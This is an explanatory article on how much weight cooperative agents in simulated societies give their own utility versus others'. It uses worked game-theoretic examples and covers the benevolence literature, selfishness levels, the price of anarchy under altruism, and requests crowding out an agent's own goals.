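# Individual incentives for cooperative agents in simulated societies

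## What cooperative agents are told to maximise

A simulated society is a computer model in which several agents act in a shared world over time and affect one another's results. Researchers use these models to study how groups of programs, robots or people coordinate, and their designers must decide what each agent tries to achieve. Suppose three agents each run a farm in a simulated valley. Agent A's water pump has begun to leak, and fixing it will take the day. Its neighbour B asks A to spend the day on B's harvest instead, because rain is coming. Agent C mills B's grain, so C would benefit from the harvest too. Whether A helps B depends on what A's designer has set it to maximise, and on how A's own farm counts towards that.

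In a rule-based simulated society, a programmer writes the agents' decision procedure by hand. *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, by Mohamed and Huhns, describes one in which cars occasionally drop mattresses on a road by accident. A car that meets a mattress can steer round it, which takes 5 clock cycles, or stop and clear it away, which takes 10. A fixed rule determines which it does.

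With reinforcement learning, the agent learns that rule instead of having someone write it. It starts by trying actions more or less at random, the simulation returns a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. After many thousands of rounds, the agent's behaviour settles. The designer controls it through the reward, which may depend on the agent's own results or be shared, meaning identical for every agent. In the newest societies, each agent is a language model that reads a written account of its situation and answers with an action. Its objective is usually a sentence in its instructions, with no numerical weight.

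Two quantities are enough for all of these. Individual utility, u_i, measures how well things go for agent i itself. Collective welfare, W, is the sum of all the agents' individual utilities, including agent i's. Economists often use "utility" more broadly. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* uses the term "social preferences" when a person's utility also depends on what happens to other people. Here u_i excludes that concern, because otherwise W would count B's harvest twice, once as B's gain and once as A's pleasure in it. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) makes the same distinction. Its agents choose by subjective payoffs, which may include regard for others, while the game's original payoffs determine how well they actually do.

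Mending the pump is a local goal, meaning a goal that an agent generates from its own situation. A may be the only one who knows that the pump leaks. The harvest comes to A as a request from outside. *Socially Rational Agents* (Hogg and Jennings, 1997) includes both kinds of goal when it describes autonomous agents as pursuing "given, or self generated, goals".

### The weight on others

A single number can express how far an agent's objective extends beyond itself:

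U_i = u_i + μ × (sum of the others' utilities)

Here U_i is what agent i maximises, and μ is the weight it gives to others. An agent is self-interested if μ = 0 and welfare-maximising if μ = 1, where it gives others the same weight as itself and U_i equals W. The table shows U_A for A's two options at three weights, using invented utilities.

| A's choice | u_A | u_B | u_C | U_A at μ = 0 | U_A at μ = 1/3 | U_A at μ = 1 |
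|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mend the pump | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Help with the harvest | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |

At μ = 0, A compares 6 with 2 and mends the pump. At μ = 1/3, the neighbours' utilities count for a third of their value, so A compares 6 + 6/3 = 8 with 2 + 12/3 = 6 and still mends the pump. At μ = 1, it goes to the harvest, for a total of 14 against 12. Helping with the harvest lowers A's utility by 4 and raises the others' combined utility by 6, so A's choice changes at μ = 4/6, or two thirds. An agent with a weight of 1/3 does respond to its neighbours' needs, but here it would leave its pump only if they gained more than 12 in total.

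The prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between individual and group interest, shows most clearly why μ = 1 is attractive. Suppose each of two agents can pay 1 to give the other 3. A self-interested agent is better off by 1 if it keeps its money, whatever the other does, so both keep it and end with nothing, although each would have gained 2 if both had given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the problem does not depend on selfishness. When the members of a group each rationally pursue their own goals, whatever those are, they may all have less success than if they had not. Two agents devoted to different charities can therefore face the same problem as two selfish ones. Setting μ = 1 removes the dilemma by giving the agents a common objective. Each then counts a gift as adding 3 to their shared total and subtracting 1, so both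 give.

### Selfless agents

A selfless agent goes further than μ = 1 by leaving its own utility out of the sum. No finite μ describes such an agent, because u_i keeps its full weight in the formula however large μ becomes.

In the table both sorts of agent would help B. They choose differently when A would lose more by helping than the others would gain. Suppose half the harvest is already in, so that A's help would raise B only from 3 to 5 and C from 3 to 4, while A would still fall from 6 to 2. A welfare-maximising agent mends the pump, because the total for all three is 12 if it does and 11 if it helps B. A selfless agent counts only B and C, whose total is 6 without its help and 9 with it, so it helps. This leaves the valley as a whole, including A's farm, 1 worse off.

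When all agents are selfless, giving can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the gift now costs the giver 3 and is worth 2 to the recipient. Two selfless agents both give, and each ends at −1 instead of the 0 they would have had by keeping their money. Heckathorn (1996) calls this game the altruist's dilemma and derives it from the prisoner's dilemma. If the value of the collective good falls far enough relative to its cost, the two middle payoffs swap places, and mutual giving becomes worse than mutual keeping. Welfare-maximising agents keep their money, because each counts its own loss of 3 against the other's gain of 2.

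Hogg and Jennings's *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making* is among the few papers that quantify the difference. In its fire-fighting simulation, each agent has one weight for its own utility and another for the sum of the others' utilities. Selfless agents have weights of 0 : 1 and "balanced" agents 0.5 : 0.5. Dividing the weight on the others by the weight on self gives μ, and the results do not always match the labels. Balanced agents have μ = 1, so they maximise welfare. In a society of six, a balanced agent's own utility is one of six equal terms, much less than the half its name suggests. Agents with a "selfish tendency" (0.75 : 0.25) have μ = 1/3, the middle weight in the table. Agents with a "social tendency" (0.25 : 0.75) have μ = 3 and count each neighbour three times as heavily as themselves, which makes them more selfless than welfare maximisers.

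### From benevolent agents to socially responsible ones

Much of the literature blurs selfless and welfare-maximising agents, largely because of the word "benevolent". The word entered the field through distributed AI, the study of how several programs can work together on a problem. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, observed that virtually everyone in distributed AI had assumed agents with identical or non-conflicting goals, which would trade information freely and carry out any task another agent requested. They named this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it. Agents in their framework have separate goals and can make binding promises. Each agent submits a list of the joint moves it would accept. A move that appears on every list becomes the deal, and an arbiter chooses if there are several.

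Most of their examples involve agents with different owners or employers, such as automated vehicles from two allied armies. In one exception, robots building a space station all have the same goal. They wrote that minor conflicts will still arise as fuel runs low or objects drift, and that the robots might handle these better by negotiating. So in the same paper that dropped the benevolence assumption, they already allowed that agents with a common goal might need to bargain like agents with different goals.

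Researchers never agreed on what "benevolent" means. Mohamed and Huhns collected definitions of the word and found two main kinds. Under the first, an agent is benevolent if it accepts every request for help, and under the second, if its goals agree with those of the agents around it. Conte and Castelfranchi use the word in a third way, for an agent that adopts others' goals without being asked. Durfee and colleagues objected that agents with common goals are really selfish, since each acts only on its own interpretation of those goals. None of these definitions specifies how much weight an agent gives its own utility, and only the first determines what A would do about the half-finished harvest. An agent that accepts every request would go to help B even if doing so ruined C, whereas a selfless agent would do that only if B gained more than C lost.

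Mohamed and Huhns's own benevolent cars are also hard to classify. Clearing a mattress takes a car 5 cycles longer than steering round it, and saves 5 cycles for each later car that would have steered round it. A welfare-maximising car would therefore clear the mattress whenever two or more such cars were coming. The simulated cars instead clear every mattress while they have time to spare and none once they risk arriving late, regardless of how many cars are behind them.

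*On being responsible* (David, Sichman and Coelho, 1999) describes two opposed models that designers could choose from by the 1990s. In top-down designs, a team divides a problem among agents and assumes they will cooperate. In bottom-up designs, an agent helps only where it expects to benefit, and nobody looks after the performance of the whole system. *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents* (Jennings and Campos, 1997) proposed a middle course, in which agents keep their local autonomy but both draw resources from the wider community and supply them to it. In the paper's experiments, these socially responsible agents performed well both individually and as a system.

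These agents follow the Principle of Social Rationality, which permits a member of a responsible society to select an action if its joint benefit, meaning the benefit to the agent and to the system combined, exceeds its joint loss. In the valley, this permits A to help with the full harvest (6 gained, 4 lost) but not with the half-finished one (3 gained, 4 lost). A welfare-maximising agent would also help only with the full harvest, but the principle doesn't require A to help.

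David and colleagues thought this the wrong kind of rule because it mentions only utilities and leaves out the goals that move an agent to act. They also objected that it requires heavy computation about every other agent. They preferred rules about goals, the first of which lets an agent pursue its own, while others let it adopt a neighbour's. Their complaint has some force for local goals. A leaking pump affects W only through the utility that the designer has attached to it, so if the designer forgot to attach any, a perfectly welfare-maximising A would let it leak. But although rules about goals allow A to mend the pump or help B, they don't settle which to do when A cannot do both. Some weighing of one farm against another is hard to avoid in making that choice.

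### Where the sum comes from

Hogg and Jennings took their method of weighing from the economist John Harsanyi, whose social welfare function is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = α_1 u_1 + α_2 u_2 + … + α_n u_n

Harsanyi showed that a social ranking of outcomes must take this weighted-sum form if three conditions hold. Each individual's preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, the social ranking obeys the same axioms, and the social ranking is indifferent between two outcomes whenever every individual is. The conditions do not fix the weights. Setting every weight to 1 gives collective welfare as defined above, while setting the agent's own weight to 1 and all the others to μ gives U_i. Harsanyi meant the function as a model of impartial moral judgement, but Hogg and Jennings turned it into a decision rule for a single agent, which can favour itself or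 its neighbours.

A sum of this kind makes sense only if its terms share a unit. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of a spare concert ticket. To give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, one has to compare the friends' enjoyment. Utilities derived from each person's own choices have no common unit. If all of A's utilities in the table are multiplied by ten, A would still make the same choices on its own account, but the totals change. Mending the pump now scores 60 + 6 = 66 and helping with the harvest 20 + 12 = 32, so the welfare-maximising choice reverses although nothing in the valley has changed. Adding 100 to all of A's utilities would raise both totals equally and leave the choice the same. As Harsanyi explains, a sum therefore needs comparable differences in utility but not comparable levels. A rule that favours whoever is worst off does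 need comparable levels.

Designers of simulations can simply assume that agents' utilities are comparable. Hogg and Jennings made this assumption after measuring every agent's success by land lost to fire. The sum of utilities then has a definite meaning, but the choice of unit still reflects the designer's judgement about whose losses matter and how much.

No agent can know all the others' utility functions, so Hogg and Jennings's agents use approximations. Hogg and Jennings expected the calculation to be practical for tens of agents but too heavy for hundreds or thousands. Errors in the approximations can lead a well-meaning agent to make a worse choice. If A believes that B's whole harvest is at stake when half of it is already in, A will leave the pump expecting a total of 14, and the valley will get 11.

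Suppose, though, that the units agree and the estimates are sound. An individual incentive is any part of an agent's objective or reward that depends on its own results or its own contribution. The case for giving one to a selfless agent is easy to make, because its objective should include its own utility but doesn't. A welfare-maximising agent already counts its own utility once, at the same weight as everybody else's, so any further stake in its own results pulls its choices away from maximising W. For example, cutting A's weight on others from 1 to 1/3 keeps A at its pump on the day of the full harvest, which lowers the valley's total by 2. This raises the question of what an individual incentive could add when every agent already aims for the best total.

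## When some self-interest can improve a group that shares one goal

With full information and perfect coordination, an individual incentive adds nothing. Suppose that every agent maximises the same W, and let a* be the best joint plan, a list of one action per agent that gives W its highest value. If agent i alone switches to a different action, the group ends up with a different joint plan, and

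W(a* with only i's action changed) ≤ W(a*)

because a* is the best of all plans, including that one. Agent i gains nothing by switching, and the same goes for everyone else. This makes a* an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain, by its own objective, through changing only its own choice. Once all the agents know a* and expect one another to follow it, they reach the highest total available, and no change to their objectives could raise it.

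The proof shows only that the best plan is an equilibrium. A group may have worse equilibria too, and the proof doesn't rule out its settling at one. The proof also assumes that the agents can work out W for every plan, that W measures what the designer cares about, and that everyone in the population maximises W. When one of these assumptions fails, an agent can sometimes do more good by favouring itself.

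### Missing information, wrong measures and exploiters

An agent usually knows the value of its own job more accurately than the value of anyone else's. Suppose A's job is worth 10 to A, and A could instead do a job for any one of five neighbours, each really worth 8. A knows its own figure exactly, but its estimate for each neighbour is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. At μ = 1, A leaves its own job whenever at least one estimate is 11, which happens 31 times in 32 and loses the group 2 each time. If μ were below 10/11, A would stay where it is. An agent that was better at statistics could keep μ at 1 and reduce its high estimates. Lowering μ is a cruder correction, because it would also make A turn down a neighbour's job that really was worth 11.

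A shared reward is a noisy signal for a learning agent because it depends on what every agent did, so the agent has trouble telling whether its own action helped.

If W, the measure of welfare, is wrong, better coordination doesn't help. A designer who left A's leaking pump out of W could compensate by giving A an extra reward for keeping its own farm in order, though correcting W would also fix the problem.

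Exploiters cause trouble more slowly. In the gift game, where an agent gives up 1 so that another gains 3, a welfare-maximising agent keeps giving to a partner that never gives back, because each gift still raises W by 2. But if the simulation copies its more successful agents, exploiters will multiply until nobody gives, since they gain 3 a round while the givers lose 1. Reducing μ is a poor defence, because the agent still gives to exploiters when μ is above 1/3 and gives to nobody when it is below. A rule for refusing known exploiters would work better.

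### Two agents who do each other's jobs

The clearest argument for self-interest comes from bad equilibria, because agents can get stuck in them even when they know everything and all maximise the right W. Suppose agents A and B each own a job, and each has time to work on only one job. A job is worth 10 to its owner if the owner works on it, 6 if only the other agent does, and 0 if nobody does.

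| Who works where | u_A | u_B | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does its own job | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Each does the other's job | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Both work on A's job | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both work on B's job | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose A and B have swapped jobs and each job yields 6, for a total of 12. If only A goes back to its own job, that job's yield rises to 10, but B's job falls to 0 because nobody is working on it. The total drops to 10, so a welfare-maximising A stays where it is. B stays for the same reason, and the total remains 8 below the 20 they would get if both went back.

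Self-interested agents never have this problem. A gets 10 from its own job whatever B does, and at most 6 if it works on B's, so both do their own jobs and the total is 20. For a weight μ in between, an agent in the swap gets 6 + 6μ by staying and 10 by returning to its own job. These are equal at μ = 2/3. Below that, the swap is no longer an equilibrium, and the best plan is the only equilibrium left.

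Welfare-maximising agents would swap jobs only if each strongly expected the other to do the same. If A thinks that B will do B's own job with probability q, A expects a total of 10 + 10q from doing its own job and 12 − 2q from doing B's. It chooses B's job only if q is below 1/6, which means it is more than five-sixths sure that B will do A's. Two agents with no history would do their own jobs. They would need something like a long habit of helping before they swapped, and if they could talk, they could agree to switch back together. Self-interest is therefore most useful here to agents that cannot easily renegotiate.

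Selfless agents end up in the swap much more easily. If B is doing its own job, B gets 10 whether or not A helps. If B is working on A's job, B gets 6 with A's help and 0 without it. For a selfless A, helping is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so A will go to B's job if it has even a slight doubt that B is doing it.

The same problem arises in act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever produces the most total welfare. In *Doing Our Best*, Hayward (2023) objects that this view treats moral guidance as guidance for reacting to the world as we find it. That world includes other moral agents, whose actions depend partly on what they think they ought to do. In the swap, A and B each do the best they can given the other's choice.

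The advantage of self-interest can disappear if the numbers change. Suppose each agent is better at the other's job, so that a job is worth 4 if only its owner works on it, 6 if only the other agent does, and 9 if both do. Swapping jobs now gives the highest total, 12. But a self-interested A always prefers its own job, where it gets 4 instead of 0 if B works on B's job, and 9 instead of 6 if B works on A's. The same is true of B, so both do their own jobs and the total is 8. Welfare-maximising agents always swap, because moving to the other's job raises the total from 8 to 9 if the other agent stays at its own job, and from 9 to 12 if it moves. The swap is stable only if the weight μ that each agent puts on the other's payoff is at least 1/2, so that 6 + 6μ is at least 9. Both agents doing their own jobs also remains an equilibrium until μ passes 4/5.

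*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) generalizes the first example's point with a simple game-theoretic model in which altruistic preferences create coordination problems that selfish agents don't have. The paper also finds that, even without a coordination failure, agents who care somewhat about others but more about themselves can have lower total welfare than agents who are all selfish.

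An invented example shows how this can happen. A decides whether to lend B a pump, and at the same time B decides whether to drain a marsh. If A lends the pump, A loses 2 and B gains 5 from watering crops with it. If B drains the marsh, A's field floods and A loses 9. B gains another 5 from draining with the pump but loses 1 from draining without it. At μ = 0, A keeps the pump and B leaves the marsh alone. At μ = 1/2, A lends the pump because half of 5 is more than 2, and B drains the marsh because 5 is more than half of 9. (A would lend even if it expected B to drain the marsh, because the pump would then make a difference of 11 to B.) A loses 11 and B gains 10, so together they are 1 worse off than two selfish agents. At μ = 1, A lends the pump, B leaves the marsh alone, and the total rises by 3. B stops draining once μ passes 5/9, so the group does worse at some intermediate weights than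 at either extreme.

### How much concern for the total is enough

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) start from self-interested agents rather than agents that share a goal, and ask how much they need to care about the total. They give each agent the objective u_i + αW. Since W already includes u_i, the agent puts a weight of 1 + α on its own payoff and α on each of the others', so μ = α/(1 + α). The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which some best plan is an equilibrium.

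To find the level, we divide an agent's gain from departing from a best plan by the resulting loss in W, for each departure by one agent that would benefit that agent. The largest of these ratios is the α that the plan requires. If several plans tie for best, the level is the smallest α that any of them requires. In the example with the experts, an agent that leaves the swap gains 3 and lowers W by 3, so the level is 1 and μ must be at least 1/2, as before.

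For a prisoner's dilemma in which each of n agents can give up c so that each of the others gains b, Apt and Schäfer derive a selfishness level of α = c/(b(n − 1) − c). The two-agent gift game has c = 1 and b = 3, so α = 1/2, or μ = 1/3. With eleven agents, each gift benefits ten others, so a weight of μ = 1/30 is enough.

Some games have an infinite level. In the tragedy of the commons, each agent takes a share s_i of a resource and receives s_i × (1 − total taken). The total payoff is highest when the agents together take half of the resource. If two agents take a quarter each and one raises its share to 0.26, it gains 0.0024 and the group loses 0.0001, a ratio of 24. If it raises its share only to 0.251, the ratio is 249. The ratio grows without limit as the increase shrinks, so no finite α keeps the agents exactly at the best plan. The group's loss can still be small. At μ = 0.9, the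 two agents settle at about 51.3% of the resource instead of 50%, and still get 99.9% of the best total.

The selfishness level of the original job swap is 0, because self-interested agents already do their own jobs. This shows a limit of the measure, which requires only that some equilibrium be optimal. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring that every equilibrium be optimal, but found that this often gives an infinite level. In their example, two players receive 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, whether the players are purely self-interested or care about the total to any degree, because neither can improve anything alone.

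A best plan that is stable at one α remains stable at every higher α. But raising α can also create a bad equilibrium, as it does in the job swap when α is high. A society that faced both the gift game and the job swap would need an α above 1/3 for the gifts and below 2/3 for the jobs. Researchers have since asked a similar question in reinforcement learning about how much of its own reward each agent can keep.

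### Worst cases in congestion games

Computer scientists have studied the effect of altruism most thoroughly in congestion games, where players choose among shared resources, such as roads or machines, that slow down as more players use them. Their standard measure is the price of anarchy, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. It equals 1 if every equilibrium is optimal. For a family of games, it is the highest value for any game in the family.

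In atomic congestion games, each player is large enough to affect the others noticeably. Caragiannis and colleagues showed in 2010 that if costs rise linearly with use and all players have the same weight μ on others, the price of anarchy is

(5 + 4μ) / (2 + μ)

The price of anarchy rises from 5/2 for self-interested players to 3 for welfare-maximising ones. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, extended the result to players with different weights and to broader notions of equilibrium. They explain that a change of route may affect many players, and an altruist who counts the harm to all of them turns down moves that a selfish player would make. More arrangements are therefore stable, including some bad ones.

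The effect is strongest in cost-sharing games, where the users of a facility split a fixed cost. Suppose ten households share an old water line that costs 200 a year, although a new one would cost 10. A self-interested household would leave, because it pays 20 for the old line and would pay only 10 for the new one, even alone. The others would soon follow. A welfare-maximising household would stay, because the old line would still cost 200 without it and the new one would add 10. If all ten households reason this way, they keep paying twenty times what they need to. Leaving is worthwhile only if μ is below 1/2, so that the 20 a household stops paying is more than the 10 it starts paying plus μ times the extra 20 its neighbours must pay. At μ = 1, the households would stay however expensive the old line was, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

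Other families of games in the table behave differently. They include valid utility games, in which players choose facilities that may duplicate one another's benefits, and nonatomic games, in which each player is too small to affect the outcome alone. The table also includes a load-balancing result, reported in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011), for players who each choose one machine from the same set.

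| Family of games | Worst-case ratio at μ = 0 | Worst-case ratio at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing among n players | n | No limit |
| Atomic congestion, linear costs | 5/2 | 3 |
| Valid utility games | 2 | 2 |
| Nonatomic congestion, linear costs | 4/3 | 1 |
| Load balancing, linear costs | 4/3 | 1 |

A ratio of 3 means that some game in the family has an equilibrium about three times as costly as its best plan. It doesn't show how many such games there are or how often players would reach such an equilibrium. The best equilibrium improves with altruism even in atomic linear games, where Chen and colleagues show that its cost is at most 2/(1 + μ) times the optimum. At μ = 1 that bound is 1, which agrees with the proof about common objectives. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of whether altruism usually helps or harms.

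The game that sets the worst case can also change with μ, so a rising bound does not necessarily mean that any one group does worse. *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) therefore holds the game fixed and varies only the weight. In one example, two players each need either resource 1 alone or any two of resources 2, 3 and 4. When a resource has t users, the cost to each is t + 9 for resource 1, t + 2.5 for resource 2, and 2t + 1 for resource 3 or 4. The total cost is lowest, at 15, when both players use resource 2, one adds resource 3 and the other adds resource 4. This arrangement is an equilibrium at every μ from 0 to 1.

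When μ is at least 0.75, the game has a second kind of equilibrium. One player uses resource 1 at a cost of 10, and the other uses resources 3 and 4 at a cost of 6. The first player could lower its cost to 8.5 by moving to resources 2 and 3, but this would add 2 to the other player's cost, which the first player counts as 2μ. At μ = 0.75, that equals the 1.5 reduction in its own cost, so it has no reason to move. The total cost is 16, about 7% above the best possible, which is far less than the general bound of 3 allows.

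Milchtaich also found a condition that rules out such losses, provided that each extra user of a resource adds at least as much to the total cost as the one before. The condition is that players can always get from one arrangement to another by moving one at a time, with the use of each resource never moving away from its new level. Greater concern for others then never raises the total cost at equilibrium, and μ = 1 guarantees the optimum. The example fails this condition because any single move changes the number of users of resource 3 or 4, which is one in both arrangements. The job swap has a similar obstacle, since the first agent to go back lowers the total before the second can raise it.

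*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* gives another reason not to read the worst-case bounds as forecasts. Concern for others can lower a group's payoffs, but only where the equilibrium strategies are unstable. A group that starts at a stable equilibrium and gradually becomes more altruistic should therefore not see its payoffs fall, although a separate bad equilibrium can still appear, as in the job swap at μ = 2/3.

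### Altruists among selfish drivers

If all drivers in a very large population count the delay they cause to others, they reach the lowest possible total delay on any road network, but this isn't guaranteed if only some do. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) compares this mixed traffic with all-selfish traffic. With linear delays, mixed traffic can cause up to 1.5 times as much total delay as all-selfish traffic. This exceeds the maximum ratio of 4/3 between all-selfish traffic and the optimum. The worst case is an even split between the two groups, and the maximum falls to 1.1 when either group makes up only a tenth of the drivers. The maximum is higher for steeper delay functions, reaching 3 for delays that grow with the fourth power of traffic.

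A small example comes close to the linear limit. Crossing a bridge takes one minute for every 50 cars on it. Five hundred drivers can use either the bridge or a 19-minute detour, and another 500 can use either the bridge or a 10-minute side road. If everyone is selfish, the first group uses the bridge, which then takes 10 minutes, and the second uses the side road, so the average trip takes 10 minutes.

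If the first group is altruistic, each of its drivers counts 10 minutes for its own crossing and another 10 for the delay it adds to the other 500 cars, so it takes the detour. The selfish drivers then move onto the bridge until it takes 10 minutes again. The average rises to 14.5 minutes, and nobody benefits. If all 1,000 drivers were altruistic, the average would be just under 10. A weight μ below 0.9 would also prevent the harm, because an altruist would then count less than 19 minutes for the bridge and stay on it.

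When each player is large enough to affect the outcome, a mix of altruistic and selfish players may never settle on stable choices. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik found that games with altruists often have no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one choice, and that deciding whether a given game has one is computationally hard.

Brown's result depends on which roads each driver can use. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) shows that in networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, adding altruists never increases the total delay if every driver may use every possible route. In the bridge example, if the altruists could use the side road, they would take it instead of the detour, and the average would return to 10 minutes.

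## How other agents' requests crowd out an agent's own goals

An agent in a busy society may have dozens of options to compare, because its neighbours keep asking it for help, whereas drivers choosing a route or two agents choosing between two jobs have only a few. If the agent gives every request the same weight as its own goals, it will spend most of its time on requests because they outnumber its goals.

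### One goal against nine requests

Suppose A has time for one task a day. It has one local goal, such as mending the pump, and nine neighbours each ask it to do another task. Each task's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so A's goals are on average as important as anyone else's. At μ = 1, A does whichever task is worth most. Each of the ten is equally likely to be that task, so A pursues its own goal on 10% of days.

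Now suppose A adds a premium of 25% to the value of its own goal before comparing it with the requests, which is the same as putting a weight of μ = 1/1.25 = 0.8 on the others. On 20% of days, the goal is worth more than 0.8, so its inflated value is above 1 and no request can beat it. On the remaining 80%, the inflated value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, like the value of a request, so the goal wins one time in ten. That adds 8%, so A now pursues its own goal on 28% of days.

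With n requests and any weight μ between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives

share of days on own goal = 1 − μ × n/(n + 1)

| Requests per day | μ = 1 | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 9 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 21% | 50.5% |

At μ = 1, the share falls towards zero as the society grows. If the agent places any premium on its own goals, the share stays above a positive minimum, because the agent's most valuable goals are then worth more to it than any possible request.

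A 25% premium nearly triples the attention A gives to its own goals and reduces the average value of its work by less than 2%. Without the premium, A does the best of ten tasks, which is worth 10/11, or about 0.909, on average. With it, A sometimes works on its own goal when a request is worth more, but only if the two values are close, so the average falls to 0.893.

A middling goal can wait much longer than the average figure of 10% suggests. If the goal is worth 0.5 and nine new requests arrive each day, A turns to it only when all nine are worth less than 0.5. This happens about once in 512 days, or about once in 69 with the premium. For some goals the wait does no harm, but a leaking pump may lose more water each week. An agent that looked ahead would count this loss and mend the pump early, but one that compares only today's values would not.

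Benevolent agents that accept every request do even worse. Mohamed and Huhns report that in Jennings and Campos's version, such agents work through their goals first come, first served. If A's own goal is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, A does it on only 10% of days, the same as a welfare-maximising agent, but the average value of its work drops from 0.909 to 0.5, so its neighbours gain less.

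### When the neglect costs the group

This arithmetic alone implies that agents which count everyone equally will rarely pursue their own goals when they receive many requests. This isn't always a loss. A turns down each neighbour's request on 90% of days too, because there is more work than it can do, and it does the most for the group by picking the most valuable task each day. A may lose nothing if its neighbours can also work on its goals, since its requests reach them in the same way.

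The group loses when A puts aside its own goal to answer a request that another agent would have met anyway. Suppose that each request has a probability p of being met by another agent if A declines, while only A knows about A's pump. A's help then adds only (1 − p) times the value of the request, so a welfare-maximising agent should multiply the value of each request by that factor. With p = 0.2, the factor is 0.8, and the 25% premium on A's own goal that looked like favouritism is exactly right. With p = 0.5, an agent that takes requests at face value adds 0.50 a day to the group's total, and one that halves them adds 0.60. A's private knowledge of the pump matters only if other agents might answer the requests. If none would, A should do the most valuable task, even if nobody else knows about the pump.

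The group loses more when many agents answer the same request. Suppose that ten agents each have one goal, each tells the other nine about it, and a second worker on the same task adds nothing. If the agents weigh all ten goals equally and believe the reported values, they all pursue the most valuable goal, and the group gets 0.91 on average. With the 25% premium on its own goal, an agent stays with that goal if it is worth more than 0.8 times the best one, so on average 2.8 goals get done and the total rises to 2.38. If each agent pursues its own goal, the total averages 5.

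These agents have the right weights, but each overestimates its own contribution because it counts the whole value of a goal that nine others are also pursuing. If they chose one after another and announced their choices, the first would take the best goal, the second the next best, and all ten goals would get done at μ = 1. An individual incentive is useful here because it separates the agents without communication, but a good system for allocating requests makes the incentive unnecessary.

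### Lorries at a warehouse

Kalenka and Jennings, in *On Social Attitudes*, developed such a system for fork-lift trucks that unload lorries at a warehouse. Each truck is an agent with its own loading bay, and lorries arrive at random with different deadlines. One truck can unload a lorry in a fixed time, say 60 minutes, and two trucks working together take half as long. Additional helpers at one lorry are therefore useful, whereas in the example of the ten goals they were wasted.

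Kalenka and Jennings define three attitudes. A responsible truck unloads only the lorries at its own bay. A helpful truck also assists others, but only when its own bay is empty or its lorry's deadline leaves some slack. A cooperative truck will put another truck's lorry first if that truck promises to help in return. Responsible and helpful trucks have no weight μ to set because their own tasks always take priority, so no number of requests can crowd out an urgent lorry at their own bay.

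This priority can cause avoidable delays. Suppose that two lorries arrive together, A's due out in 60 minutes and B's in 30. If each truck unloads its own, both lorries leave after 60 minutes and B's is half an hour late. The result is the same if A is helpful, because its own lorry leaves it no spare time. If both trucks cooperate, they do the same amount of work but clear B's lorry in the first 30 minutes and A's in the next 30, so both leave on time.

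B now risks missing a deadline of its own. If another lorry arrives at B's bay at minute 30 and is due out at minute 90, B is still repaying A and can't start on it until minute 60. Working alone, B then gets the lorry out half an hour late. Kalenka and Jennings therefore distinguish a one-shot commitment, which ends when B has repaid A, from an ongoing one, in which the two trucks help each other for as long as either is in danger of missing a deadline. Under an ongoing commitment, A would stay and help, and the new lorry would leave on time. But if lorries keep arriving at both bays, the commitment might never end.

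Trucks can also take an altruistic stance, agreeing to help even though they know they will miss some of their own deadlines. This is the only stance in which a truck knowingly sacrifices its own tasks to other trucks' requests. Altruistic trucks never withdraw their help, whereas an "unreliable" helpful truck leaves as soon as a lorry arrives at its own bay.

The trucks exchange messages so that they don't all rush to help at the same bay. A truck in difficulty asks for support, collects the offers and chooses among them. Its first choice is one reliable helper that is free for exactly as long as needed, followed by one that is free for longer, then several reliable helpers, then several unreliable ones. It turns to cooperative trucks last, because they want something in return. A truck with time to spare can also announce that it is free, then pick one of the replies and reject the others.

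Kalenka and Jennings (1999), in *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, tested a decision principle in a simulation of the warehouse and concluded that it lets both the individual agent and the whole system perform well. Hogg and Jennings, who place its attitudes under the Principle of Social Rationality, note that the 1999 work doesn't consider how agents should decide when time and computing power are short, and has no procedure for an agent that belongs to several groups. Kalenka and Jennings (2002), in *Distinguishing social agent behaviour*, added the benefit to particular subgroups as a separate consideration, alongside the benefits to the agent and the whole system.

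### Helping only with time to spare

Mohamed and Huhns warn that benevolence harms an agent that is always helping and "never makes any progress towards its own goals". Their cars protect their own goals in much the same way as the helpful trucks. Each car has a random time limit of 32 to 96 clock cycles for a road that takes 32 cycles to drive without obstacles, and benevolent cars stop clearing mattresses once they have no time to spare.

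With mattresses falling at the default frequency, benevolent cars had shorter average journeys than non-benevolent ones at every traffic density, although the difference was small in very heavy traffic. The advantage disappeared once the mattress frequency setting went above 40%. Mohamed and Huhns say this happened partly because the benevolent cars ran out of spare time and stopped clearing mattresses. They add that a cleared stretch might help only one other car before the next mattress fell, in which case clearing took 10 cycles, the same total that the two cars would have needed to steer round the mattress.

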